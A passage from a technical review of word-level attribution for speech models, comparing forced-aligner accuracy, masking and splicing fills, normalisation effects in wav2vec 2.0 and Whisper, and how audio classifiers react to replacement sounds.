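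On both TIMIT and Buckeye, a collection of American English conversations, the gradient method was more accurate than the recogniser's own timing for only four of the sixteen recognisers tested. Three of those were streaming models, which transcribe while the person is still talking and tend to output words late. For Whisper large-v3 on TIMIT, the mean error was 55 milliseconds with the gradient method and 42 with attention. Calculating the gradient three-quarters of the way up the encoder, the depth that worked best on Buckeye, reduced the error to 33 milliseconds. The method is also slow, taking 277 milliseconds to compute the gradients for each second of audio, compared with 24 for an ordinary run. Zeyer and colleagues don't propose it as a practical aligner.

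Deletion tests give another reason to avoid gradient-based alignment. The gradient is itself an attribution, so if it comes from the recogniser under test, it marks where that model is sensitive, which may not be where the speaker said the word. A separate aligner locates words without relying on that model's sensitivity.

### Errors on TIMIT and Buckeye

Zolkepli ran existing aligners at their default settings and compared them with hand-marked word boundaries. In the table, a positive start or end error means the aligner placed that boundary later than the hand-marked one.

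| Aligner | Method | Mean error, TIMIT | Mean error, Buckeye | Within 20 ms, TIMIT | Median start error, TIMIT | Median end error, TIMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFA | Hidden Markov model | 19.1 ms | 21.0 ms | 68% | −3 ms | +2 ms |
| Qwen3-ForcedAligner | Language model trained on MFA's times | 30.1 ms | 30.9 ms | 41% | −4 ms | −2 ms |
| MMS, gaps left open | CTC | 37.5 ms | 41.4 ms | 35% | +40 ms | −18 ms |
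| WhisperX | CTC | 46.9 ms | 50.2 ms | 30% | +60 ms | +1 ms |
| stable-ts | Whisper's attention | 77.5 ms | 61.3 ms | 21% | −22 ms | −51 ms |

MFA's errors are about as small as the differences between human transcribers. When four transcribers marked the same Buckeye speech, their word boundaries differed by 26 milliseconds on average.

Zolkepli also trained Whisper on hand-marked word boundaries to predict word times. The version released by Scicom, Zolkepli's employer, had a mean error of 10.6 milliseconds on TIMIT. On four Buckeye speakers not used in training, its error was 11.2 milliseconds, compared with 21.5 for MFA. The model had trained on other speakers from the same collections, so part of its advantage may come from learning how those annotators placed boundaries. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller improvement over MFA for Olign, a commercial aligner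 from the first authors' company. Olign's error on TIMIT was 18.2 milliseconds, compared with 21.8 for MFA, but it was slightly worse than MFA on Buckeye (22.5 against 21.3).

WhisperX's mean error on TIMIT ranges from 34 to 110 milliseconds between papers. Rousso and colleagues measured 34 milliseconds, Chu and colleagues 37, and Zolkepli 47. *Word Timestamps and Speaker Attribution with a Non-Autoregressive LLM* (Kons, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) reports 64. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026), written by MFA's own developers, reports 110. Part of the variation arises because MFA's developers scored only start times, where WhisperX is weakest. Some of it must have another cause, because Rousso and colleagues and Kons and colleagues both scored end times and their results still differ by 30 milliseconds. MFA's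 error was between 19 and 22 milliseconds in all four papers that tested it.

Some of these errors are systematic, which an average of absolute errors hides. Chu and colleagues found that Whisper's own word times were about 150 milliseconds early at both the start and the end, so the word lengths were nearly right and a check on lengths alone would have missed the problem. Seven of eight commercial recognition services marked word starts late, three of them by more than 50 milliseconds. The streaming models that Zeyer and colleagues tested marked word starts about 390 to 480 milliseconds late on Buckeye.

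A tester can measure the typical offset on a few hand-marked recordings and subtract it, but this only partly works because the offset varies with the word's first sound. In Zolkepli's test, MMS placed the start of a word 33 milliseconds late when the word began with a vowel, but only 6 milliseconds late when it began with a sharp burst of sound. Moving every start 33 milliseconds earlier would put the second group 27 milliseconds too early.

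Poor recording conditions also make alignment less accurate. When Chu and colleagues added noise, music, background voices or echo to Buckeye, MFA's mean error rose from 21 to 36 milliseconds. Long recordings can cause much larger errors. Rousso and colleagues ran MFA on Buckeye recordings that averaged almost nine minutes, and the mean error was 977 milliseconds, though the median was 14. Most words were aligned accurately, but the alignment had drifted badly in places. Cutting long recordings at pauses before aligning them makes this drift less likely.

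### Coarticulation

Even a perfect aligner couldn't separate two words completely, because speakers start moving their lips and tongue for the next sound before they finish the current one. This is called coarticulation. In "the bedroom", the lips begin to close for the "b" during the vowel of "the", which changes how the vowel sounds. In "heat down", the tongue often closes once for both the "t" and the "d". A mask wide enough to remove every trace of a word therefore also removes part of its neighbour, and a narrower mask leaves traces of the word in the audio.

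People who mark boundaries by hand follow conventions. TIMIT's annotators counted the short silence before the burst of a "d" or "t" as part of that sound, so after a pause, the word "down" is marked as starting in silence. Speakers also drop and change sounds. In Buckeye, 58.7% of words are pronounced differently from their dictionary form, so an aligner that uses a dictionary often tries to align sounds the speaker didn't make.

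### What a late boundary does to the scores

Suppose that "heat" lasts from 1.00 to 1.30 seconds and "down" from 1.30 to 1.60, and that the aligner places every boundary 50 milliseconds late. Masking "heat" then removes the sound from 1.05 to 1.35 seconds. The first sixth of "heat" survives, and "down" loses its first 50 milliseconds, including most of the "d". With invented probabilities, leave-one-out might give these scores for the label "decrease", which starts at 0.90:

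| Word masked | Probability, correct times | Attribution | Probability, late times | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heat | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| down | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

"Down" loses a quarter of its score because its beginning is still audible when the tester masks the word. "Heat" scores ten times too high because its segment now includes the start of "down". The ranking doesn't change here, but two words with closer scores could easily swap places.

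A deletion test that uses the same boundaries can't reveal this mistake, because masking the segment labelled "heat" does lower the probability by 0.20. A good faithfulness score shows only that the attribution is correct for that stretch of sound, even though it is wrong for the word.

A CTC aligner causes a different error because it tends to cut words short at both ends. If it places a word's start 40 milliseconds late and its end 18 milliseconds early, masking leaves 58 milliseconds of the word in the audio. That is about a fifth of a 300-millisecond word but more than half of a 100-millisecond "the". The mask doesn't cover neighbouring words, so the word's score shrinks without shifting to them. The effect is probably largest for short words.

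A quick check is to shift all the word boundaries 25 milliseconds earlier, then 25 milliseconds later, and recompute the scores each time. For ten words with leave-one-out, this takes 20 extra runs. If the top-ranked word changes, the ranking is too sensitive to alignment to support a claim about that word.

### SGPA: moving boundaries to quiet places

Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha (2026), in *SGPA*, adjust the boundaries after alignment. Spectrogram-Guided Phonetic Alignment prepares recordings for Shapley values in four stages:

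1. It splits the transcript into words and characters and records which characters belong to which word.
2. A multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model and a Viterbi search give each character approximate start and end times, as in other CTC aligners.
3. It searches a short window around each boundary for a quieter and more stable place to cut.
4. It merges the characters back into words, so that each word becomes one segment.

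The third stage is the new part. For an estimated boundary t_est and a window W from t_est − δ to t_est + δ, the program chooses:

t_final = the t in W with the lowest value of 0.8 × E[t] + 0.2 × SF[t]

E is the energy of the sound, and SF is the spectral flux, which measures how much the spectrum changes from one frame to the next. This should move the boundary into a pause if there is one nearby. But in continuous speech, the quietest moment may fall inside a word. For example, the sound almost stops before the "t" of "heat" is released, and a boundary placed there would put the release in the segment for "down". Pozorski and colleagues didn't compare their boundaries with hand-marked ones or run the pipeline without the third stage, so we don't know whether the refinement helps.

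SGPA was tested on LFM2-Audio-1.5B, a model that takes in speech and replies in speech. With the model's own audio units, estimating the Shapley values for one recording in a female voice took an average of 2,552 model calls and 30 minutes. Using SGPA's words instead took 59 calls and just over a minute.

Almost all of this saving comes from having fewer units. The number of calls the estimator may use grows with the square of the number of units, so going from about 50 units to seven should cut it by a factor of about 51, close to the measured factor of 43. Using words from MFA would presumably save as much. For seven words, an exact calculation needs only 128 calls and would take less than two and a half minutes at the same speed, so there is little reason to approximate.

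The attributions also changed in concentration. Pozorski and colleagues compared three measures for a male and a female voice, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. The share held by the top 20% of units rose, by 0.86 standard deviations for the male voice. The largest difference was −1.37 standard deviations in entropy, which is higher when attribution is more even. They interpret this as a more even spread, but if the differences were calculated as the value with SGPA minus the value without it, a negative number indicates a less even spread.

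The number of units also affects these measures directly. If every unit had the same score, the top 20% would hold 20% of the attribution with 50 units, but 29% with seven, because 20% of seven rounds up to two. The change in concentration is therefore weak evidence of which segmentation gives the better explanation. The first part of the recording received a disproportionate share of the attribution both before and after the change of units.

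All the evidence comes from one model and 100 short English prompts read by synthetic voices, which are probably easier to align than people talking in a noisy room. Pozorski and colleagues showed that Shapley values for spoken words are practical to compute, but they ran no faithfulness test, so it is unknown whether those values reflect what the model relied on.

### Errors in the transcript

An aligner normally assumes that the transcript is correct. If a recogniser writes "seat" for "heat", the segment may still be in about the right place, but the explanation credits a word that nobody said. If the recogniser misses "down", that word has no segment, and its sound either stays in every altered recording or becomes part of the segment for "heat", which then gets the credit for "decrease". If the recogniser adds a word that nobody said, the aligner gives it audio that belongs to the words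 next to it.

Zolkepli tested how far such errors spread by changing 10% of the words in TIMIT's transcripts and measuring the boundaries of the unchanged words. Zolkepli trained the CTC aligner in the table on hand-marked boundaries.

| Change to the transcript | MFA | CTC aligner | Scicom's released aligner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.1 ms | 16.3 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Wrong words | 32.2 ms | 18.7 ms | 10.8 ms |
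| Missing words | 64.7 ms | 32.3 ms | 10.7 ms |
| Extra words | 35.0 ms | 25.2 ms | 10.7 ms |

Missing words increased errors most for MFA and the CTC aligner, which stretched neighbouring words to cover the gaps. The released aligner's accuracy barely changed, but it had been trained on transcripts with the same kinds of artificial error, so real recognition errors might affect it more. Kons and colleagues tested their own aligner, also trained on transcripts with missing words, on real recognition errors. Its average error on eight English test sets was 26 milliseconds with correct transcripts and 29 with Whisper's. That average covers only words that Whisper got right, and even a robust aligner can't provide a segment for a word missing from its transcript.

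How often transcription errors occur depends on the speech. In Pastor and colleagues' experiments, WhisperX had a word error rate of 1.7% on Fluent Speech Commands, 7.5% on Italian commands and 15.8% on acted emotional conversations. If errors were independent, about 92% of five-word commands would have a perfect transcript at the 1.7% rate, but only 18% of ten-word sentences would at the 15.8% rate. Real errors tend to cluster, so the 18% figure is probably too low. All three datasets came with reference transcripts, and aligning those with the audio would have avoided transcription errors.

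Speakers of less-studied languages are likely to get worse segments. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, MFA's English model was trained on about 3,500 hours of speech and its Hausa model on 21. MFA has no model for Malay or Indonesian. Zolkepli used single words from 90 other languages to test an aligner trained only on English boundaries. Its mean error was 22 milliseconds for languages in Whisper's original training data and 33 for the rest. Training on boundaries from many languages reduced these errors to 14 and 17, although the test had only one speaker per language.

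When a language has no alignment model of its own, a model for another language can sometimes be used instead. McAuliffe and colleagues aligned Korean speech with MFA's English model by mapping Korean phonemes to English ones. After they adapted the model to the recordings, its phoneme boundaries were off by 15.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 14.8 for the dedicated Korean model.

Comparisons between groups of speakers can be misleading if alignment is less accurate for some groups. If a recogniser misses more words from people with a particular accent, their explanations will have more missing and misplaced segments, and their faithfulness scores may be lower even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Wu and colleagues used hand-marked phonemes, so recogniser errors can't have caused the gap they found between men and women. Without such marks, a tester who compares groups should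 correct the transcripts for every group and check the boundaries on a small hand-marked sample from each.

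## What silencing, cutting or replacing a segment does to the signal

Once an aligner has located the start and end of a word, the tester has to decide what the model should receive in place of the word. Masking always replaces the removed audio with another signal, as *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* points out. Splicing the word out adds no new sound, but it shifts everything after the cut earlier.

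Take "Turn the bedroom heat down" again, and suppose that the recording lasts two seconds, with "bedroom" from 0.80 to 1.20 seconds.

| Method | What it leaves of "bedroom" | What it adds | New length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | Its length and position | Digital silence with an abrupt edge at each end | 2.0 s |
| Splicing out | Nothing between the boundaries | A join between "the" and "heat" | 1.6 s |
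| White noise | Its length and position | A hiss with equal energy at all frequencies | 2.0 s |
| Pink noise | Its length and position | A duller hiss, stronger at low frequencies | 2.0 s |
| Average spectrum | Its length, position and share of the average | A steady sound with the recording's typical mix of frequencies | 2.0 s |
| Room tone | Its length and position | Background sound copied from elsewhere in the recording | 2.0 s |
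| Attenuation by 40 dB | The whole word, at a hundredth of its amplitude | Nothing | 2.0 s |
| Learned mask vector | Its length, position and traces in nearby frames | A vector that stood for hidden frames in training | 2.0 s |

Every method except splicing shows how long the missing word lasted, which is a clue to what it was. In *Read My Lips*, Razlighi, Ning and colleagues (2026) restored missing speech in videos with the help of a language model, giving it the length of each gap, the surrounding words and some guesses from a lip reader. A classifier of spoken commands could use the same clue if only a few words ever appear between "the" and "heat".

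### Making the fills

Replacing a segment with zeros requires no settings, and Pastor and colleagues did this for their word-level explanations. But a real pause contains breath, room noise and equipment hum, so it is easy to distinguish from a run of zeros. Razlighi and colleagues found 99.9% of zeroed gaps by looking for stretches of at least 50 milliseconds that were 70 dB quieter than the recording's peak.

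Wav2vec 2.0 sometimes receives zeros as input. Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2* documentation page tells users of the base model to pad short recordings with them. This padding comes after the speech ends, though, so it doesn't prepare the model for a silent gap in the middle of a sentence.

When noise replaces a word, its level matters as well as its type. White noise as loud as the missing word keeps the recording's total energy the same, but it also reveals how loud the word was. Razlighi and colleagues used much quieter pink noise, which they call comfort noise. They measured the loudness of short frames outside the gap and set the noise at the 10th percentile, so about 90% of those frames were louder.

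White noise has equal energy per hertz, so the wide high-frequency bands of a log-mel spectrogram collect more of it. A segment filled with white noise therefore looks like a strong hiss, a little like a long "s". Pink noise has equal energy per octave, so it spreads more evenly over the bands.

An average-spectrum fill replaces the word with the recording's mean level at each frequency. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* computes it from a short-time Fourier transform, which gives a magnitude and a phase for each frequency f at each time t. The fill takes the average magnitude μ_f over the whole recording and keeps the original phase θ:

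fill(f, t) = μ_f × e^(iθ(f, t))

The average includes the word that the fill is supposed to remove. "Bedroom" takes up a fifth of the recording, so it contributes a fifth of the values in each average, and more than a fifth of the total if it is loud. Averaging only the other words would avoid this. Keeping the original phase doesn't affect the results in that study, because its classifiers discard phase. But if a tester converts the result back into a waveform for wav2vec 2.0, the phase may restore traces of the word.

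The same study has a noise version, in which each magnitude is the absolute value of a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation μ_f. This version has the same expected energy as the steady one but fluctuates over time. The study draws the noise once per recording and reuses it under every mask, so two masks never differ because of the random draw. Testers who use white or pink noise should do the same, or average over several draws.

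Room tone is closest to what a microphone would pick up if the speaker paused. Razlighi and colleagues built it from the quietest 5% of 32-millisecond frames outside the gap, joined with 5-millisecond crossfades. Their recordings lasted 4.8 seconds, so this gave about seven frames. In our two-second command, the 1.6 seconds outside "bedroom" contain 50 frames, so the quietest 5% is only two or three. Filling the 400-millisecond gap would repeat these frames several times, which could add a flutter. If the speaker doesn't pause, the quietest frames may also contain soft speech. A few seconds of background recorded with the same microphone would solve both problems, but most datasets don't include this.

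Attenuation is the weakest form of removal. Lowering a word by 40 dB divides its amplitude by 100 and its energy by 10,000, which may make it inaudible. In a log-mel spectrogram, however, this only subtracts the same amount from every band, so the word keeps its pattern until its values reach the bottom of the spectrogram's range. Whisper's range is 80 dB, so if the peak of "bedroom" was the loudest point in the recording, it is still about 40 dB above the bottom after attenuation. A model could still recognise the word, and we could then learn very little from a small fall in the output.

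Only models trained with a learned mask vector have one. During pre-training, wav2vec 2.0 was trained to identify the correct sound for each masked frame from a set of alternatives, using the surrounding frames. Baevski and colleagues also masked frames during fine-tuning, and Hugging Face's default settings do so for about 5% of frames, in spans of ten. The vector is therefore part of the model's training input, unlike a silent gap in mid-sentence. It isn't neutral, though, because pre-training taught the model to infer the masked sound from context. If the context makes "bedroom" easy to predict, the model's output may stay the same when the word is masked, even though the model normally relies on its sound.

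### Abrupt edges and crossfades

Zeroing a word usually cuts the waveform in the middle of a vibration, so one sample might be 0.2 and the next 0. This sudden jump contains energy at all frequencies, and a listener hears a click. In a spectrogram it appears as a brief vertical stripe, which can look like the burst of air in a "t" or "k". Zeroing "bedroom" in "the bedroom heat" could therefore add something like a consonant at the end of "the" and another at the start of "heat".

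For a jump of height A, the amplitude at frequency f is A / (2πf), so it only halves each time the frequency doubles. The remedy is to fade the sound out over a few milliseconds. A straight-line fade lasting T seconds multiplies the amplitude at each frequency by

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|, which is never more than 1 / (πfT)

A 5-millisecond fade weakens the click by at least 24 dB at 1,000 Hz and at least 36 dB at 4,000 Hz. At 100 Hz it weakens the click by only about 4 dB, but speech usually has plenty of energy of its own at low frequencies. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the waveform is level just before the cut, which is only roughly true of speech.

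When the fill is noise or room tone, a crossfade fades the speech out while fading the fill in. Smoothing the join is as necessary with noise as with zeros, because the first sample of the noise rarely matches the last sample of the speech.

The fade has to overlap some speech. If it lies inside "bedroom", the first and last 5 milliseconds of the word remain at reduced volume, which is 2.5% of the word's length. A straight-line fade keeps a third of the energy on average, so about 0.8% of the word's energy remains if the energy is evenly spread. Placing the fade outside the word removes "bedroom" completely but reduces the volume of "the" and "heat" for 5 milliseconds each. Both effects are small compared with typical alignment errors. A 50-millisecond fade inside the word would leave a quarter of "bedroom" at least partly audible, and an even larger share of a short word like "the".

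Fades matter most next to very short sounds. The burst at the start of a "d" may last only about 10 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond fade can leave or remove a good part of it. To avoid fades, a tester can move each cut to the nearest point where the waveform crosses zero, usually a few milliseconds away. This removes the jump but leaves a sharp corner, which also spreads energy across frequencies, though much less at high frequencies than a jump does.

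Razlighi and colleagues tried to remove every trace of the missing words by zeroing the audio from 80 milliseconds before them to 80 milliseconds after, while staying at least 20 milliseconds away from the neighbouring words. They rejected any position where this rule left part of a missing word audible, and avoided spans that began or ended with a common function word or a filler, where alignment is least reliable. These rules work for someone who can choose which words to remove. A deletion test has to score every word, including "the" in the middle of continuous speech, so it can't use such wide margins without cutting into the neighbouring words.

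### Splicing against masking

Pastor and colleagues replaced segments with zeros instead of splicing them out, to rule out any effect of shorter recordings. Another of their experiments suggests that length has a limited effect on classifiers of spoken commands. When they sped up and slowed down "Turn up the bedroom heat", the predictions changed only at the fastest speed, which almost halved the recording's length. Over the whole test set, speeding recordings up lowered the probability of the action label by 0.13 on average, and of the object and location labels by 0.07 and 0.06. Some of those drops probably came from the faster speech itself, which splicing doesn't produce. The shorter length that results from cutting one word may therefore have little effect on the prediction.

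Other reasons to keep the length fixed are stronger. Splicing out a word shifts the start and end times of every later word, so the tester has to update them before removing another. Computing Shapley values also requires an output for the recording with every segment removed, and if the segments cover the whole recording, splicing leaves nothing to run the model on. Keeping only "bedroom" leaves 0.4 seconds, which wav2vec 2.0 turns into 19 frames instead of 99. A fall in the probability could then mean that the other words mattered, or that the model handles very short recordings badly.

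Splicing out a word adds no pause, which matters for deepfake detectors that rely on silence. It also removes the word's length as a clue, which makes it the nearest equivalent to deleting a word from text.

The join can sound unnatural even after a crossfade. Because of coarticulation, the vowel of "the" still has traces of the "b" that began the deleted word, but it now runs straight into the "h" of "heat". The pitch may also jump, and any pauses on either side of the deleted word merge into one longer pause. A crossfade overlaps the two sides of the join, so a 5-millisecond crossfade shortens the recording by another 5 milliseconds.

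Masking is the more practical default for most tests on short commands because it works for any combination of words. Splicing is a useful second test when the model may respond to pauses. If a word ranks first under masking but has almost no effect when spliced out, the gap left by masking may explain its high score.

### How normalisation changes the rest of the recording

Changing one word can change the model's input throughout the rest of the recording, because many speech systems normalise each recording first. They subtract the mean of the samples and divide by their standard deviation. Hugging Face's software for preparing wav2vec 2.0 inputs does this by default.

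Suppose "bedroom" holds 40% of the recording's energy. Replacing it with zeros leaves 60%, so the standard deviation falls to √0.6, or 0.775, of its original value. Normalisation then divides by this smaller standard deviation, which raises the amplitude of the remaining words by a factor of 1 / 0.775 = 1.29, or 2.2 dB.

More generally, if the word held a share p of the energy and the fill brings back a share q, the factor is 1 / √(1 − p + q). After a splice that removes a share d of the length, it is √((1 − d) / (1 − p)). The factors for "bedroom", with p = 0.4 and d = 0.2, are:

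| Replacement | Factor for the other words |
| --- | --- |
| Noise as loud as the word | 1.00 |
| Noise at the recording's average power | 1.12 |
| Splicing out | 1.15 |
| Zeros | 1.29 |

Replacing a word with quiet room tone or attenuating it by 40 dB amplifies the remaining audio by nearly the same factor as replacing it with zeros. This factor grows as the test removes more words. If the removed words held 80% of the energy, the rest would be amplified 2.24 times. A loud word could then get a higher score than a quiet one partly because removing it changes the volume of everything else.

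The tester can prevent this by computing the mean and standard deviation once, from the unaltered recording, and using them for every altered copy. The tester may also need to check whether the software normalises each recording separately. In one version of the wav2vec 2.0 code in PyTorch's audio library, the normalisation covers the whole array it receives, so altered copies placed in the same array share a mean and a standard deviation. The result for one copy can then depend on which others were run with it.

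Wav2vec 2.0 base applies a second normalisation inside the model. Baevski and colleagues trained the models for the smaller LibriSpeech dataset without normalising the waveform, and normalised the output of the first convolutional layer instead. The printed structure of the fine-tuned base model in Shen's notebook includes this normalisation. The model normalises the output of each of the layer's 512 filters separately, over the whole recording.

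This cancels the 1.29. If the whole waveform gets louder by some factor, the output of every filter grows by the same factor, and the normalisation divides it out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. But removing a word still changes the rest of the recording, because each filter's output is rescaled by an amount that depends on how much of that filter's energy came from the word. Suppose that "bedroom" produced 70% of the energy in a filter that responds to low frequencies and 10% in one that responds to hiss. With the word zeroed, the first filter's output for all the other words grows by a factor of 1.83 and the second's by 1.05. This shifts the balance towards low frequencies throughout the rest of the recording.

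Reusing the original waveform's mean and standard deviation can't prevent this shift, because it happens inside the model. A tester with access to the code could also reuse the first layer's statistics from the original recording. Otherwise, filling the segment with sound that has about the same energy and mix of frequencies as the speech keeps the shift small.

The same layer also turns zeros into non-zero values. Its filters have no constant term, so a stretch of zeros produces zeros, but the normalisation then subtracts each filter's average output, rescales the result and adds a learned offset. The later layers therefore receive a steady pattern of values for the gap, and this pattern depends partly on the rest of the recording.

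### How far one word reaches in wav2vec 2.0

"Bedroom" occupies samples 12,800 to 19,199. Wav2vec 2.0 uses overlapping frames of 400 samples, one starting every 320 samples, so frames 40 to 58, counting from zero, lie entirely inside the word. Frame 39 contains 20 milliseconds of "the" and 5 of "bedroom", while frame 59 contains 20 milliseconds of "bedroom" and 5 of "heat". Masking the word in the waveform therefore produces 19 frames that contain only fill and two that mix speech with fill. Any click from an abrupt edge falls in the mixed frames.

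Before the first Transformer layer, another convolution gives each frame information about its position relative to the others. It spans 128 frames, or 2.56 seconds, so it reaches about 1.28 seconds in either direction. The two-second command has only 99 frames, and the 21 frames that touch "bedroom" are near the middle, so a change to them affects every frame. In longer recordings, the Transformer layers can still spread the change to every frame.

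The test is meant to measure some of this spread, since a model can legitimately use "bedroom" to interpret "heat". But the fill spreads in the same way. After zeroing, the vectors for "heat" also contain information about a 400-millisecond silence, so we can't tell from the output how much of a change came from the missing word and how much from the silence.

### The floor in Whisper's spectrogram

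A log-mel spectrogram has no value for true silence, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The software has to substitute a minimum. In a copy of Whisper's code on Hugging Face, the steps are:

1. Raise any energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ and take the logarithm to base 10.
2. Find the highest value in the clip, M, and raise anything below M − 8 to M − 8.
3. Add 4 and divide by 4.

Eight units on this scale are 80 dB. After the last step, the loudest point has the value M/4 + 1 and the floor is M/4 − 1. A stretch of zeros therefore gets a value that depends on the loudest sound anywhere in the clip, unless the clip is so quiet that the fixed minimum in the first step is higher than this floor.

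Suppose M is 2, so the floor is −0.5, and the loudest point is in "bedroom". If the tester zeroes "bedroom" and the next-loudest point is 10 dB lower, M falls to 1 and the floor drops to −0.75. Unlike with waveform normalisation, the other words keep their values, but anything still at the floor moves down by 0.25, and very faint sounds that were below the old floor become visible.

This can affect most of Whisper's 30-second input. The example in Mintlify's documentation page *log mel spectrogram* pads the waveform with zeros to 30 seconds before computing the spectrogram, so a two-second command comes with 28 seconds of padding, all of it at the floor. Removing the loudest word would change more than 90% of the spectrogram's values, while removing a quieter word of the same length would leave the padding unchanged. Whether this changes the transcript has to be tested, but a tester can avoid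 the problem by taking M from the original recording and using it for every version.

Masking also affects the spectrogram slightly beyond the masked segment. Whisper's 25-millisecond windows overlap, so two or three columns at each edge contain both speech and fill. Each window gives less weight to sound near its ends, but on a logarithmic scale even a weak trace stands out against a floor 80 dB below the peak.

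### Masking the waveform, the spectrogram or the encoder's frames

Masking the waveform removes all the original sound between the segment's boundaries. It works with any model, including one that accepts only sound files, and the tester can listen to the result. But the altered sound goes through every later step, so masking can change the normalisation, the floor and the mixed frames at the edges.

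Masking the finished spectrogram avoids the first two problems, because the software has already computed the mean, the standard deviation and the floor. In *SPES*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) use this method to explain speech recognition and translation. They normalise each spectrogram to a mean of zero and then set the masked parts to zero, so zero represents the recording's average energy, not silence. They chose this fill because SpecAugment had used it during their models' training, so the altered inputs should resemble the training data. Masking the spectrogram also allows finer masks than masking the waveform, since it can remove some frequencies at a given moment and keep the others. SPES groups neighbouring points with similar energy into patches, and can hide one band of a vowel without silencing the whole vowel.

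The meaning of zero depends on the model. In Whisper's scaled spectrogram, zero corresponds to an energy of 10⁻⁴. In the example where M is 2, that is 60 dB below the loudest point and 20 dB above the floor. Writing zeros into this spectrogram would add a faint, steady sound with the same value in every band. A tester who wants silence needs to write the floor value instead.

Spectrogram masking leaves a little of the word behind. A column centred just outside "bedroom" still includes up to 12.5 milliseconds of it, because the window extends that far on each side of its centre. Masking an extra column or two at each end would remove these traces, but also some of "the" and "heat".

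In wav2vec 2.0, the tester can also mask the frames output by the convolutional layers, replacing them with zeros or the learned mask vector. Shen's notebook finds a word's frames by dividing its start and end times, in samples, by 320, which gives frames 40 to 59 for "bedroom". This leaves frame 39 unmasked, although it contains the first 5 milliseconds of the word. Masking frame 39 as well would remove those 5 milliseconds, but also 15 milliseconds of "the" that no other frame covers.

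A subtler trace of "bedroom" remains because the first layer's normalisation computed its statistics while the word was still in the recording. The frames for "turn" and "down" therefore slightly reflect how much energy the missing word had in each filter. But those frames stay exactly as they were in the original run, so the mask doesn't change the tone of the remaining speech. This trade-off seems worthwhile when the tester has access to the model's code, because a rough indication of energy is unlikely to identify a word, while a shift in every other frame could easily affect the output.

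The mask has to go in before the positional convolution, as it did in training. After the convolution, frames more than a second away may contain information about the word, and after a few Transformer layers any frame could hold most of the information the model uses from that word. Erasing the 20 vectors for "bedroom" halfway through the Transformer might leave the prediction unchanged even if the model depended entirely on that word. The test would then measure whether the model still depends on those positions at that depth, so a low score wouldn't show that the sound was unimportant.

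Another option is to leave the frames in place and exclude them from the Transformer's attention with a mask, as some models do for padding. Hugging Face advises against passing an attention mask to wav2vec 2.0 base, which was trained without one. The larger versions that accept a mask use it to exclude padding, so excluding a word mid-sentence would still differ from what they were trained on.

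## How speech and audio models respond to the replacement sound

A deletion test assumes that the model treats a masked word as missing. But the model may respond to the replacement sound itself or infer the word from context, and either changes the score. Much of the evidence comes from music and everyday sounds, and less from speech.

### Explanations of a singing-voice detector

In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020), Mishra, Benetos and colleagues explained the predictions of a neural network that detects singing. The detector takes about 1.6 seconds of a spectrogram and outputs the probability that someone is singing at its midpoint. The researchers divided each excerpt into ten equal slices and used a version of LIME to find the three most influential. They compared five ways to fill the masked slices: zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in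 the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, and random noise.

The explanations changed with the replacement sound. In one excerpt, to which the detector gave a 0.915 probability of singing, the top three slices were 1, 4 and 3 when the replacement was zeros, but 5, 7 and 8 when it was the average value. In seven of the first eight excerpts examined, no slice ranked in the top three with all five replacement sounds.

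Random variation may account for some of this. LIME needed at least 50,000 altered copies per excerpt before repeated runs mostly agreed, and when the fill was the dataset's lowest value, the explanations were usually unstable even at 70,000. But ten slices can be kept or replaced in only 1,024 combinations. Running each combination once would have taken much less computation and, with a fixed fill, would have removed the variation entirely.

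Mishra and colleagues then made excerpts with singing in known places by taking instrumental recordings of 50 songs and replacing three of the ten slices with the vocals alone. The detector found singing in 656 of these excerpts. The last row of the table shows the result expected from picking three slices at random.

| Fill | All three slices correct | At least two correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excerpt's average value | 34% | 83.7% |
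| Zeros | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Random noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt's lowest value | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18.3% |

As a replacement, the average value did best, but its lead almost disappeared when only two correct slices were required. The excerpt's lowest value, which is close to silence, was clearly the worst. A value of zero doesn't necessarily represent silence on this kind of logarithmic spectrogram.

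These percentages measure how well the explanations located the singing, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. The detector only judges the midpoint of each excerpt, so vocals near the edge may have had little influence on its output. A faithful explanation could leave out such a slice and be counted as wrong. Mishra and colleagues also point out that the detector was trained on singing mixed with instruments, so these excerpts were unlike its training data.

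### Outputs for fully masked clips

*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, by García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, examined the fills directly, without ranking them by accuracy. The study used 1,100 clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. Speech and whispering were only two of the 22 categories it sampled, so its results mostly concern general audio.

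The three classifiers give each of 527 labels a separate probability. One is AST, a Transformer, and the other two are versions of a convolutional network called PANNs. Both PANNs versions had the same training data, but only one was trained with SpecAugment, which sets patches of the spectrogram to zero. AST was also trained with SpecAugment. The table shows which label most often ranked first when a fill replaced the whole clip, and that label's average probability.

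| Classifier | Zeros | Average spectrum | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AST, with SpecAugment | Silence (0.61) | Mains hum (0.69) | White noise (0.47) |
| PANNs, without SpecAugment | Silence (0.33) | Buzzer (0.22) | White noise (0.34) |
| PANNs, with SpecAugment | Music (0.19) | Sine wave (0.51) | Static (0.23) |

The average-spectrum fill also kept some information about the clip it came from. AST gave "Mains hum" a probability of 0.83 when the fill came from a clip of frying food, but only 0.24 when it came from a clip of whispering.

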